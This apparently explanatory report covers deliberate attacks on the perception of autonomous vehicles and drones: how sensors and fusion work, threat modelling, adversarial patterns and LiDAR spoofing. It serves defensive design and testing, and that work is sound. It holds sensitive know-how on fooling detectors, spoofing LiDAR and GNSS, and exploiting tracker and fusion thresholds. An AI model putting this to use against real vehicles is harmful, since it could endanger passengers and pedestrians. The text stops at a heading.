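# Protecting the perception of autonomous vehicles and drones against deliberate attack: what sensor diversity adds

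## How vehicles and drones perceive, and how that can be attacked

An autonomous vehicle or drone steers using data from its sensors. The sensors detect light, laser echoes, radio echoes and satellite signals, and software uses the data to identify nearby objects and work out their positions and the vehicle's own location. Engineers call this chain the perception pipeline. Robotaxis already rely on it to carry passengers. The US operator Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving in more than ten cities. Small drones use a shorter pipeline with fewer sensors.

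An attacker outside the vehicle can change the signals its sensors receive without touching its computers. A sticker can make a camera-based detector miss a stop sign, and a radio transmitter can give a satellite receiver a false position. A common defense is sensor diversity, which means carrying sensors that work on different physical principles, in the hope that an attack that fools one will not affect another. It is still unclear when a second kind of sensor makes an attack harder, and by how much.

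### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the pedestrian as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. No attacker was involved, but every stage that an attacker could target took place between detection and braking.

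Perception begins with the sensors. Waymo (2024) described its newest sensor set as having 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 LiDAR units (sensors that measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses), with overlapping views out to 500 metres. A detector, normally a neural network, then converts the raw data into boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Sensor fusion combines the evidence from the different sensors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned encoder that takes in camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects, whereas textbook diagrams show detection and fusion as separate steps. Waymo tunes this encoder for speed, and its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains why in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, using the example of an object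 that appears from behind a parked car.

A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so that a series of boxes becomes one moving person with a speed and a heading. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design. A Kalman filter predicts where each known object's box should be in the next frame. The tracker then matches new boxes to predicted ones by how much they overlap, and corrects its estimate. To guard against detector errors, it starts a new track only after 6 frames of consistent detection and deletes one only after 60 frames without a match. These settings, which Jia and colleagues took from earlier work, correspond to 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds at 30 frames per second. A car at 17 mph covers about 1.5 metres in the 0.2 seconds needed to start a track.

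The planner predicts where each tracked object will go and chooses a path and speed for the car. Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks the chosen trajectory before the car follows it. The controller then turns the plan into steering and braking. Each module relies on the correctness of the one before it, so an error near the start can affect how the car brakes, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.

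An older crash shows how such an error spreads through the software. In March 2018 a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the software's records. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. LiDAR detected her at 5.2 seconds, when the label became "other", and over the next four seconds it switched repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would continue along the neighbouring lane. The predicted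 paths of the woman and the car did not cross until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road; she had been looking at her phone. No sensor had failed. Radar and LiDAR had registered something in the road for more than five seconds, but the software kept changing the object's label and losing its history, which disrupted the processing that followed. In a system of that design, an attacker could cause the same failure by making a person's label change repeatedly, without hiding the person from the sensors. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

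### A drone with one camera

*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of false-signal attacks on robotic vehicles, uses the same model for cars and drones, with three stages of perception, planning and control. In this model, perception estimates the state of the surroundings (obstacles, lanes, people) and the state of the vehicle itself (position, velocity). Both matter on the road, while in the air an error in the vehicle's estimate of its own state can cause a crash.

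A small drone might carry one camera, one inertial unit and one receiver for GNSS, the global navigation satellite systems, which include GPS. The flight software adds up readings from the inertial unit's accelerometers and gyroscopes to estimate how the drone has moved over the last few seconds. Small errors accumulate, so a filter keeps correcting the estimate with the satellite position. The camera feeds a detector and perhaps a tracker, which locate obstacles or a landing spot. Since only the camera is used to detect objects, the software cannot check its detections against those of another sensor.

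Xu and colleagues trace how a false signal moves through this chain. A false position that places the drone inside a no-fly zone can force it to land. False inertial data can destabilise it directly, without first causing a planning error. The two halves of perception also interact. Interference with the inertial readings can trigger needless motion compensation in the camera, which blurs the image and causes the detector to mislabel objects.

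The Tempe car depended far less on satellites. It used GPS to fix its position when the automated system was switched on, then checked its place on the route mainly by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. A cheap drone has no such second way to find its position. Khan and colleagues leave drones out of their survey for a related reason, which is that drone sensing is often simpler and relies on different instruments. Applying a robotaxi result to a drone therefore requires a separate argument.

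### What each sensor measures, and what it takes for granted

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. It does not measure distance, so software infers that from size, perspective or a second viewpoint. Cameras supply information the other sensors cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign. Their weak point is the neural network that interprets the images, because it relies on surfaces looking roughly as they did in its training data. A printed pattern on a sign can make the network misinterpret the image even though the camera's pixel values are correct.

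LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and times its return. If the pulse comes back after a time $\tau$, the distance is $d = c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An object 30 metres away returns the pulse after about 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Repeating the measurement in many directions gives a cloud of 3D points. The calculation assumes that the light reaching the detector is the sensor's own pulse, reflected once from a solid surface. Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. In a LiDAR spoofing attack, the false signal is light timed so that the sensor processes it as a reflection of its own pulse.

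Automotive radar does something similar with radio waves. It transmits a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes the returning echo with the tone it is sending then. Because the echo is delayed, the two tones differ in frequency by an amount proportional to the distance. Motion towards or away from the radar shifts the frequency again (the Doppler effect), which gives velocity directly. Radar works in darkness, fog and rain, but it separates neighbouring objects less finely than LiDAR or a camera. It treats a signal with the right shape and timing as an echo of its own transmission, and it detects only objects that reflect radio waves back towards it.

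A GNSS receiver transmits nothing and depends entirely on signals from elsewhere. Each satellite broadcasts its position $s_i$ and the time of sending. From the apparent travel time the receiver computes a pseudorange,

$$\rho_i = \lVert r - s_i \rVert + c\,b,$$

where $r$ is the receiver's unknown position and $b$ the unknown error of its clock. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, hence the need for at least four satellites. The solution is only as good as the assumption that the signals come from the satellites. Xu and colleagues, writing in 2022, attribute the vulnerability of GPS to a lack of signal authentication: a stronger false signal can draw the receiver away from the true one, and whoever controls the apparent delays or the message contents then controls the computed position. Jamming is cruder. It overwhelms the receiver so that it returns no useful signal.

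The case for sensor diversity depends on the physical differences between these assumptions. For example, ink on a sign doesn't change the travel time of a laser pulse. The case is weaker when the shape or material of a single object affects several sensors at once.

### Where the streams meet

Designers can combine sensor data at three points in the pipeline. Early fusion joins raw or barely processed data, for instance by attaching the colour of the matching pixel to each LiDAR point. In feature-level fusion, a separate network computes an internal representation of each sensor's data, and a later layer merges these representations. Late fusion produces a finished list of detections from each sensor's data and then compares the lists. Waymo's single encoder appears to use feature-level fusion, though the company does not say at which layer the streams merge.

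All of them need a common geometry. To find the pixel that belongs to a LiDAR point $p$, the software first moves the point into the camera's coordinates with a calibration matrix, which encodes how the two sensors sit relative to each other, and gets $(X, Y, Z)$ with $Z$ as the depth. It then projects:

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + u_0, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + v_0,$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(u_0, v_0)$ is the centre of the image. Late fusion does this for the corners of a whole 3D box and compares the resulting rectangle with the camera's box. Khan and colleagues give the usual test. The two detections count as the same object if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds a threshold.

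Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 200 pixels. If one sits 25 pixels to the side of the other, they share 15,000 square pixels out of 25,000, a ratio of 0.6. At an offset of 50 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the first pair matches and the second counts as two unconfirmed objects. The projection also divides by $Z$, which discards depth. A point 1 metre to the right at a distance of 10 metres lands on the same pixel as a point 2 metres to the right at 20 metres. Two sensors can therefore pass the overlap test even when they give different distances to the object.

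### How an attacker optimises a pattern

An adversarial pattern is a printed, painted or projected design that someone has optimised to make a model err. In the simplest case the attacker has one image $x$ and searches for a slightly altered image $x'$ that maximises the probability of a wrong label $y^*$. Patterns made this way usually stop working when the camera moves or the light changes, which for a while suggested that vehicles had little to fear from them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, removed that limitation by putting the changes of view into the objective. They called the method expectation over transformation:

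$$\max_{x'} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is one view of the object, with a particular angle, distance, brightness and printing error. $T$ is the range of views the attacker wants to cover, with a probability for each. The first term is the average, over those views, of the log-probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Because of the logarithm, a view in which the wrong label has almost no probability contributes a large negative number, which pushes the search towards patterns that work in nearly every view. The second term is the average visible difference between the altered object and the original. Its weight, $\lambda$, reflects how much the attacker cares about being noticed, and can be zero. Attacks on road scenes often confine the change to a patch of fixed size instead.

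The optimiser draws a batch of random views, computes how the objective would change with each colour on the surface, adjusts the colours slightly and repeats. This requires the model's gradients, so the basic form is a white-box attack, made with full knowledge of the model. The original work targeted image classifiers. For detectors, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes an extension that averages over the detector's candidate boxes. To hide an object, the attacker replaces the objective's first term with one that lowers the detector's confidence at the object's location.

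Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface optimised to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a pri​nted baseball as the intended target, "espresso", in 59 photographs. The method gives no guarantee outside the range of views chosen for the optimisation, and a wider range generally requires a larger change to the surface. The simulated camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2, whereas a car approaching a sign from 50 metres to 5 covers a factor of 10, so the turtle is weak evidence for what a pattern can do on a road.

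### Five outcomes, and what "success" counts

The effects of an attack on perception fall into five groups.

| Outcome | What perception delivers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Nothing, where a real object stands | A pedestrian disappears from the list of objects |
| Create | An object that does not exist | A phantom car causes an emergency stop |
| Misclassify | A real object under the wrong label | A person becomes a bicycle |
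| Displace | A real object, or the vehicle itself, in the wrong place or at the wrong speed | A drone's computed position moves into a no-fly zone |
| Blind | No useful data from the sensor | A jammed satellite receiver loses its fix |

One outcome can cause another later in the pipeline, as at Tempe, where a wrong label produced a wrong predicted path. Blinding is somewhat different because missing data is itself a warning sign. Xu and colleagues excluded jamming from their survey because it gives the attacker less precise control and is generally easy to detect.

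The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, which differs between studies. For the turtle, it was the share of photographs in which the attack succeeded. On a moving vehicle, a per-frame rate is a poor guide to the attack's effect until it has been tested with the tracker. Under the settings above, an attack on the detector alone has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames to remove an object from the tracker. If frames were independent, an attack that worked in 98% of them would succeed throughout a given run of 60 about 30% of the time. One that worked in 72%, a road-test figure that Jia and colleagues cite, would almost never do so. Real failures tend to cluster, at long range for instance, so the true odds could be considerably better for the attacker.

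An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues used 20 recorded driving clips to test an attack that shifted the detected box slightly to one side instead of only erasing it. The tracker accepted the shifted box, computed a false velocity from it and moved the track away from the real object. With three frames altered, the attack succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% of the time for attacks aimed only at the detector. The false track can persist for two seconds after the detector has recovered.

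### Bad luck and bad intent

Engineers have long tested perception against fog, blur, dirt and lost data. Such corruption tests differ from attacks in what they compute. Let $L$ be the size of the perception error. A corruption test estimates an average over conditions $C$ that are likely to occur, and an attack looks for the maximum over the set $A$ of things an adversary is able to do:

$$\text{corruption: } \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\,[L(c)] \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \; \max_{a \in A} L(a)$$

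If one input in a million makes a detector fail, a test with 10,000 random samples has about a 1% chance of including it. An optimiser that follows the gradient may reach it in a few hundred steps. A low average error therefore does not guarantee a low maximum error. Resistance to attack does not guarantee good performance in bad weather either, since dense fog can do more damage than any sticker and may be beyond what the attacker can produce. In expectation over transformation, the attacker searches for a pattern that works well on average across viewing conditions that nobody controls.

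Published work does not always distinguish deliberate attacks from other sensor disturbances. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five fusion models on recorded driving data and disturbed one sensor at a time. Their radar disturbances were depth errors, ghost points and missing points. They describe all three as attacks, and some imitate known physical attacks, but they set the type and strength in advance and did not optimise them against the models. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered one model's detection score from 0.380 to 0.370 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 10% ghost points raised it slightly, to 0.386, whereas an attacker would try to lower it. The experiment shows that these models tolerate poor radar data, but it did not test what happens when an attacker picks the few radar points that matter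 most.

Strong blur on the camera image alone cut the scores of both object-detection models by about a quarter, even though the radar data were intact. According to Zhou and colleagues, this happens because the models generally propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that fit a proposal. Radar data used this way can refine the distance to a pedestrian but can hardly recover one the camera branch has missed. The presence of a second sensor therefore does not by itself show that a vehicle is harder to attack. To find out whether and how much the sensor helps, a tester has to give the same attacker the same goal in the same scene, with and without the second sensor, and compare what equipment, knowledge and access the attacker needs and how often the attack works.

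## Defining the attacker before testing anything

A threat model is a written description of the attacker a system has to withstand, including what they want, what they can reach, what they know and how often they can try. Without one, a test result is hard to interpret. For example, an attack that fails in 90% of runs may be a small risk if the attacker gets a single chance, but a serious one if they can come back every evening. The threat model also has to come before the choice of sensors, because a sensor that stops one attacker may make no difference to another.

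### Eight fields and the choices in each

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by three goals: making the system unavailable, making it produce an output that suits the attacker, and extracting private information such as training data or model weights. For a vehicle, it helps to state the goal as a movement. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker wants the car to stop or leave its lane. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker puts a fixed pattern on their own car so that the victim's software falsely detects a cut-in and the victim brakes.

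An attacker's physical access may be limited to the surroundings, for example to putting a sticker on a sign, or may extend to touching the vehicle's exposed sensors. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get inside the vehicle's systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes that the attacker has already broken in and can alter data on its way from the sensors to the perception model. A second sensor adds little protection against that attacker, because one break-in may give access to both data streams.

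Distance and time in view determine how many frames an attack can affect. Suppose a pattern on a parked van hides it from a camera between 50 and 5 metres away. A car approaching at 30 mph covers that distance in about 3.4 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 100 frames. If the pattern works only between 20 and 5 metres, the attacker has about 34 frames. The tracker that Jia and colleagues describe deletes an object only after 60 frames without a match, so it would keep the van on its list throughout the shorter attack.

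Attackers fall into three standard categories according to how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but may still be able to give the model inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box tests mainly as a check against the worst case.

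A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly or train a substitute for it. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone with the same unit on a workbench might be able to feed it that many chosen images, but nobody could do so with a passing robotaxi. An attacker who trains a substitute can optimise a pattern against it with full knowledge of the substitute, then rely on the pattern also working on the real target, which is called transfer.

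Equipment covers cost, size and skill. Xu and colleagues use three price bands (under $100, $100 to $1,000, and over $1,000) and ask whether the device is larger than a mug.

The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance that at least one of $n = 30$ attempts succeeds is 79%. The threat model also has to define what counts as an attempt, because an attacker who puts a sticker on a sign once gets another chance with every vehicle that passes.

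Xu and colleagues separate an attacker's tolerance for being seen into two parts, which are whether people can notice the attack and whether the attacker has to be present. An attacker can paste a sticker and leave, but has to keep a transmitter within range while operating it. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* lets the attacker use a conspicuous pattern, on the grounds that no human is driving. Some attackers don't try to hide. In July 2026 a man stood on the roof of a stopped Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood and pulled pieces off its LiDAR, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026).

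The last field is the attacker's ability to adapt after a failure. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), the attacker optimises a texture in a simulator, then prints it and applies it to a car. Correcting the texture after that means printing another. The attacker in *Beyond Crash* (2026) drives ahead of the victim with a large screen on the back of the car, and can change the displayed pattern while driving.

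### Changing one field

The road-vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 offers a way to turn some of these fields into a number. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out its example values. The analyst scores five factors and adds them:

$$S = \text{time} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{window} + \text{equipment}$$

A higher sum means a harder attack. The standard rates an attack's feasibility as high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. "Window" means the window of opportunity, which combines access and time.

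An attack's feasibility rating can change from high to low depending on what the attacker knows. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) compares two attackers on a data channel inside a vehicle. One uses only public information and needs at most a week (1 point), proficient skills (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and a laptop (0). The total is 8, which is high feasibility. The other relies on confidential design data (7), which also requires an expert (6) and up to a month (4). With the same window and equipment, the total is 21, which is low feasibility. An analyst who considered only the second attacker would underestimate the risk.

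Publishing an attack can also raise its feasibility rating, even if the vehicle hasn't changed. Suppose the first person to work out an attack is an expert (6) who needs five months (17) and specialised equipment (4), with public information and unlimited access to a unit. The total is 27, which rates as very low. Once the method is public, a proficient attacker (3) with the same equipment might need only a month (4), which gives 11, or high. Breier and Hou found that one type of hardware attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on what others had already published and whether the attacker owned the unit. Smart-card certifiers avoid part of this problem by rating the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do.

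The score omits several of the eight fields, with no factor for the number of attempts, tolerance of being seen or adaptation. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the method to camera attacks but also leaves out elapsed time, a factor worth up to 19 points, so its totals can't be compared with totals that include it. The standard's two other example methods are cruder still. Both rate every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility, even pulling a LiDAR unit apart by hand.

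A designer also cannot choose a defense from a single number, because the right choice depends on the attacker. If the attacker wants the camera to miss the patterned van and has only a printer, LiDAR is a strong defense, because ink does not remove the van's laser echoes. If the attacker learns that LiDAR detected the van and changes the van's shape or surface as well, the designer has to test both sensors against the same object. If the attacker has broken into the car's software, access control and authenticated sensor data matter more than either sensor. If the attacker only wants the car to stop, they can park an unpatterned van across the lane. Every sensor then detects the van correctly, so adding sensors will not get the car moving again.

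### What published studies assume

In a review published in April 2026, Khan and colleagues examined which attackers researchers have studied. They started from 124 candidate papers and kept 48, all peer-reviewed and published between 2019 and 2025. They classified each paper by seven dimensions: the sensor attacked, the stage of the pipeline, the goal, the attacker's knowledge, the attack surface (an object in the world or interference with the sensor), the test environment, and whether the study proposed sensor fusion as a defense. They also identified 20 attack methods, counting methods as distinct if they differ in medium, target module or physical principle. One paper can contribute to several methods.

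| What Khan and colleagues counted | Studies out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Attack on the sensor's input | 41 |
| Attack on a later processing step | 7 |
| Attack on the fusion step | 6 |
| Defense aimed at several sensors or at fusion | 16 |
| Any real-world test | 15 |

The first three rows add up to more than 48 because some studies attack at more than one stage. Khan and colleagues also say that about 75% of the studies propose no defense or only a narrow one, which does not match the count of 16, a third of the total. Even the 16 give limited support for sensor diversity. Khan and colleagues note that researchers often recommend fusion after breaking a single sensor, without testing whether fusion would have stopped their attack.

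Six studies at the fusion level are too few to show how hard fusion is to attack. The small number may reflect the cost of the research as much as the difficulty of the attacks. Coordinated attacks need expensive equipment and several kinds of expertise, and companies rarely let academics examine their fusion software. Khan and colleagues cite only four studies that interfere with several sensors at once.

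The selection has other gaps. Khan and colleagues cover only road vehicles. The search terms they list include LiDAR, camera and radar spoofing but not satellite spoofing, and they mark GPS as a target in only two studies in their table. That is a serious omission for drone designers. Xu and colleagues survey 71 papers, including work on drones but none on jamming. Peer-reviewed papers are also a poor record of crime. They describe what researchers found interesting and could publish, so they are unlikely to include attacks that failed or that needed only a traffic cone.

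Studies assume different levels of attacker knowledge for different sensors. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while LiDAR and radar studies tended to assume white-box access. They attribute this to the greater practicality of visual manipulation. The availability of camera models may also contribute, since it makes a substitute for the target model easy to find. Researchers who assume white-box access may give themselves more knowledge than an attacker needs. The review also includes black-box attacks on camera-LiDAR fusion by Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), so the pattern does not prove that LiDAR is safe from attackers who lack knowledge of the model.

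"White-box" can refer to different kinds of knowledge. For a camera attack it usually means knowing the network's weights, but an attacker sending false radar echoes also needs to know the timing of the radar's signal. In Khan and colleagues' simulated attack on two sensors, the attacker has no access to weights but knows roughly how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other. A threat model is clearer if it lists knowledge of weights, thresholds, sensor positions and signal timing separately.

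### A robotaxi in a city and a drone in a war

The vandal in the table below is based on recent cases in Denver and Los Angeles. The entries for the criminal group and the army are assumptions that a designer could start from and revise.

| Field | Robotaxi, vandal | Robotaxi, criminal group | Camera-guided drone, army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop, soil or damage the car | Stop it to rob a passenger, or stage a crash | Make the drone miss, crash or land within reach |
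| Physical access | The street and the outer sensors | The same, perhaps with a stolen unit or an insider | The route, the radio spectrum and crashed drones |
| Distance and time | Arm's length, for minutes | Tens of metres, for seconds, at a chosen place | Up to kilometres, for much of the flight |
| Knowledge | That the car stops for obstacles | Public information and a substitute model | Little at first, approaching white-box after captures |
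| Equipment | Cones, eggs, bare hands | Printed patterns, vehicles, a transmitter | Jammers, spoofers, decoys and laboratories |
| Attempts | Dozens, on different cars | Some rehearsals, then a few real attempts | One or more on every flight |
| Being seen | Accepts it | Avoids identification | Accepts it unless it draws fire |
| Adaptation | Repeats what worked | Revises between rehearsals | Specialists revise the method and share it |

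Police in Denver have linked one man to at least 30 attacks on Waymo cars since the service opened there in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, which draws on New York Times reporting. He stopped his own car in front of them, placed orange cones around them and threw eggs. Cleaning has cost about $2,000, and prosecutors at first declined to bring charges because the cars had no lasting damage. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model, and the cars' perception was correct because the cones in the road were real.

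Threat models often leave out an attacker who uses real traffic cones to make a vehicle stop. The goals in Khan and colleagues' taxonomy are all errors of perception, such as a missed object, a phantom or a misread lane, and a car that stops for real cones has made no such error. Stopping can still put people at risk. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandalism left a passenger helpless in a Waymo. Attacks that exploit a safe stop therefore belong in a robotaxi's threat model, even though no sensor fails.

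A robotaxi that cannot make sense of its surroundings can at least brake and wait for help, but a drone has no equivalent. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), which covers small civil drones, reports that a drone that loses its control link hovers, returns home or makes a forced landing, depending on its settings. Against an army, each of these can fail. Hovering uses up the battery within the enemy's range, and a fixed-wing drone cannot hover at all. Returning home requires a position, and most small drones navigate only by GPS, which the enemy may also be jamming. A forced landing may hand the drone to the enemy. The designer therefore has to decide how the drone should continue with degraded data, and which losses are acceptable. An operator may accept losing some drones, since they carry no crew,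 but cannot accept losing a taxi passenger.

The knowledge field also changes over time as the attacker captures drones. Breier and Hou describe an equivalent attacker for cars, an analyst who has a unit of the same type in a laboratory and an unlimited window of opportunity for anything identical across units. If every drone carries the same model and thresholds, capturing one intact exposes the whole fleet, whereas capturing a key unique to one drone exposes only that drone. Weight and power limits restrict the designer's options further, since every added sensor shortens the flight or displaces payload.

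### Secrecy, fixed attacks and wrong labels

Published threat models give several reasons not to count the secrecy of the model as a defense, as designers sometimes do. The attacker in *Beyond Crash* infers the likely design of the driving software from the car's make and model and from public information. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attacker downloads the weights of an open-source model that the target uses, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* lists break-ins, insiders and model extraction as further routes. These are assumptions, not evidence that anyone has obtained a robotaxi company's weights. But hardware often gives attackers access. Seven of the ten published attacks on automotive components that Breier and Hou examined used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. An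 attack developed on one model can also work against another that stays secret. Breier and Hou give a hardware component no credit for resisting attack until there is evidence that it does, and the same rule suits secrecy. A tester can first measure the system against an attacker who has the model, then report separately how much harder the attack becomes without it.

Another mistake is to choose the attack before building the defense and never change it. Let $a_0$ be an attack made for the undefended system, $D$ the defense, $A$ everything the threat model allows, and $L$ the resulting error. The two tests measure different things:

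$$\text{fixed: } \; L(a_0, D) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } \; \max_{a \in A} L(a, D)$$

The adaptive result can never be lower than the fixed one, because $a_0$ is a member of $A$, and it can be far higher. Consider a fusion check that accepts a camera detection only if its box overlaps a LiDAR box by more than 0.5. It rejects every phantom car that exists only in the camera image, so protection looks perfect in a test with such phantoms. An attacker who knows the threshold can instead shift a real car's camera box by 25 pixels. With boxes 100 pixels wide, as in the earlier example, the overlap is still 0.6, so the check accepts the false position.

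NIST says that researchers have repeatedly published defenses they had tested only against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke them. It recommends testing defenses against strong adaptive attacks. In practice, the tester gives the attacker the defense's code and thresholds, includes the defense in the attacker's objective, and allows several rounds of revision. NIST treats adaptive attacks as a form of white-box attack because the attacker knows the defense. On a road, an attacker without access to the software can also adapt by watching whether the car brakes and trying something else.

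Counting every wrong label as harm also distorts results. If the software labels a van as a truck for three frames, the car will probably drive the same way. If it labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, the predicted path may change, as it did at Tempe. Xu and colleagues separate attacks that only cause a perception error from those that also change how the vehicle moves, and concentrate on the second kind. A test can make the same distinction by defining harm as an event, such as a car failing to brake for a person in its path or a drone leaving its planned route by more than a set distance. It can then count how often that event occurs with and without the attack.

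## Estimating the difficulty of attacking each sensor

Once a designer has a threat model, they can estimate how hard it would be for the attacker to deceive each sensor. That depends on how close the attacker has to get, how accurately they have to aim, how precisely they have to time a signal, what they need to know beforehand and whether anyone will see them. A single ranking of sensors from easy to hard would be misleading, because hiding an object from a sensor and creating a false one can require very different skills. This section covers LiDAR at the greatest length because it has the most detailed record of physical experiments.

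### LiDAR: drawing a false car

To put a false point in a chosen place, an attacker has to detect the LiDAR's pulses, work out where the sensor is in its scan, and send back a pulse with the right delay. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao et al., 2020) reports doing this for at most 200 points, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points.

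Sun and colleagues added patterns of 60 points, a small fraction of what a real car returns, to lidar scans from recorded drives. Three different designs of detector then reported a nonexistent car 5 to 8 metres ahead about 80% of the time. A car partly hidden behind another also returns few points, and the detectors had not learned to distinguish that case from a nearby car in full view, which should return many. Sun and colleagues also wrote a software check for laser beams that pass through a supposedly solid object, which cut the attack's mean success rate to 5.5%.

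That check depends on the attacker being unable to draw a complete car. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) showed that this no longer held for the same sensor. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across about 82 degrees, enough for the full surface of a nearby car. They also tested newer LiDARs, which earlier work had ignored. Of the seven models on which they measured injection, only the VLP-16 let them choose the shape the false points formed. A second older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The other five, all newer, had features that disrupted the attacker's timing.

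### Random timing and fingerprinted pulses

Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. Their value against attackers is a side effect.

Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires each pulse, so the attacker can no longer predict the next one. A timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false point by 3 metres. Since the error changes with every pulse, the points of a false car scatter along the beams and no longer form the shape of a car.

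How much timing variation protects a LiDAR depends on the detector that processes its points. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* measured the timing variation of five newer LiDARs and applied it to false cars in a simulation. The false cars fooled five detector designs in 80% to 100% of cases without the variation, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. The paper also compared two versions of one design that differed only in their training data. With the variation applied, the version in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, reported the false cars 10% of the time on average, while a version trained on the public nuScenes dataset reported them every time.

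The nuScenes version will report a car from as few as 10 points, which makes a fake car easy to create but a real one harder to hide. A designer therefore has to test a LiDAR together with the detector that will use its data, against both kinds of attack.

Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR recognise its own light. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but measurements of one model, the Hesai XT32, suggest that it sends two pulses per distance measurement and varies the gap between them. It rejects returns with the wrong gap. Only 113 false points got through on the XT32, about 2% of the points in the area under attack.

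Even 100 points can be enough to create a false object. In simulation, reducing a false car to 100 randomly chosen points lowered the attack's success rate by only 3% on average, although the simulation assumed that each remaining point landed exactly where the attacker wanted it. A more complex fingerprint would let fewer false points through, but it needs more pulses per measurement, and eye-safety rules cap the total laser power. If a sensor divides a fixed amount of energy among $n$ pulses, each carries $1/n$ of it. An echo from a large surface weakens with the square of distance, so the range of a single pulse shrinks to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its former value, or half with four pulses. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* suggests designing better codes that use few pulses, or moving to a wavelength that the eye tolerates better.

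### Erasing a real object

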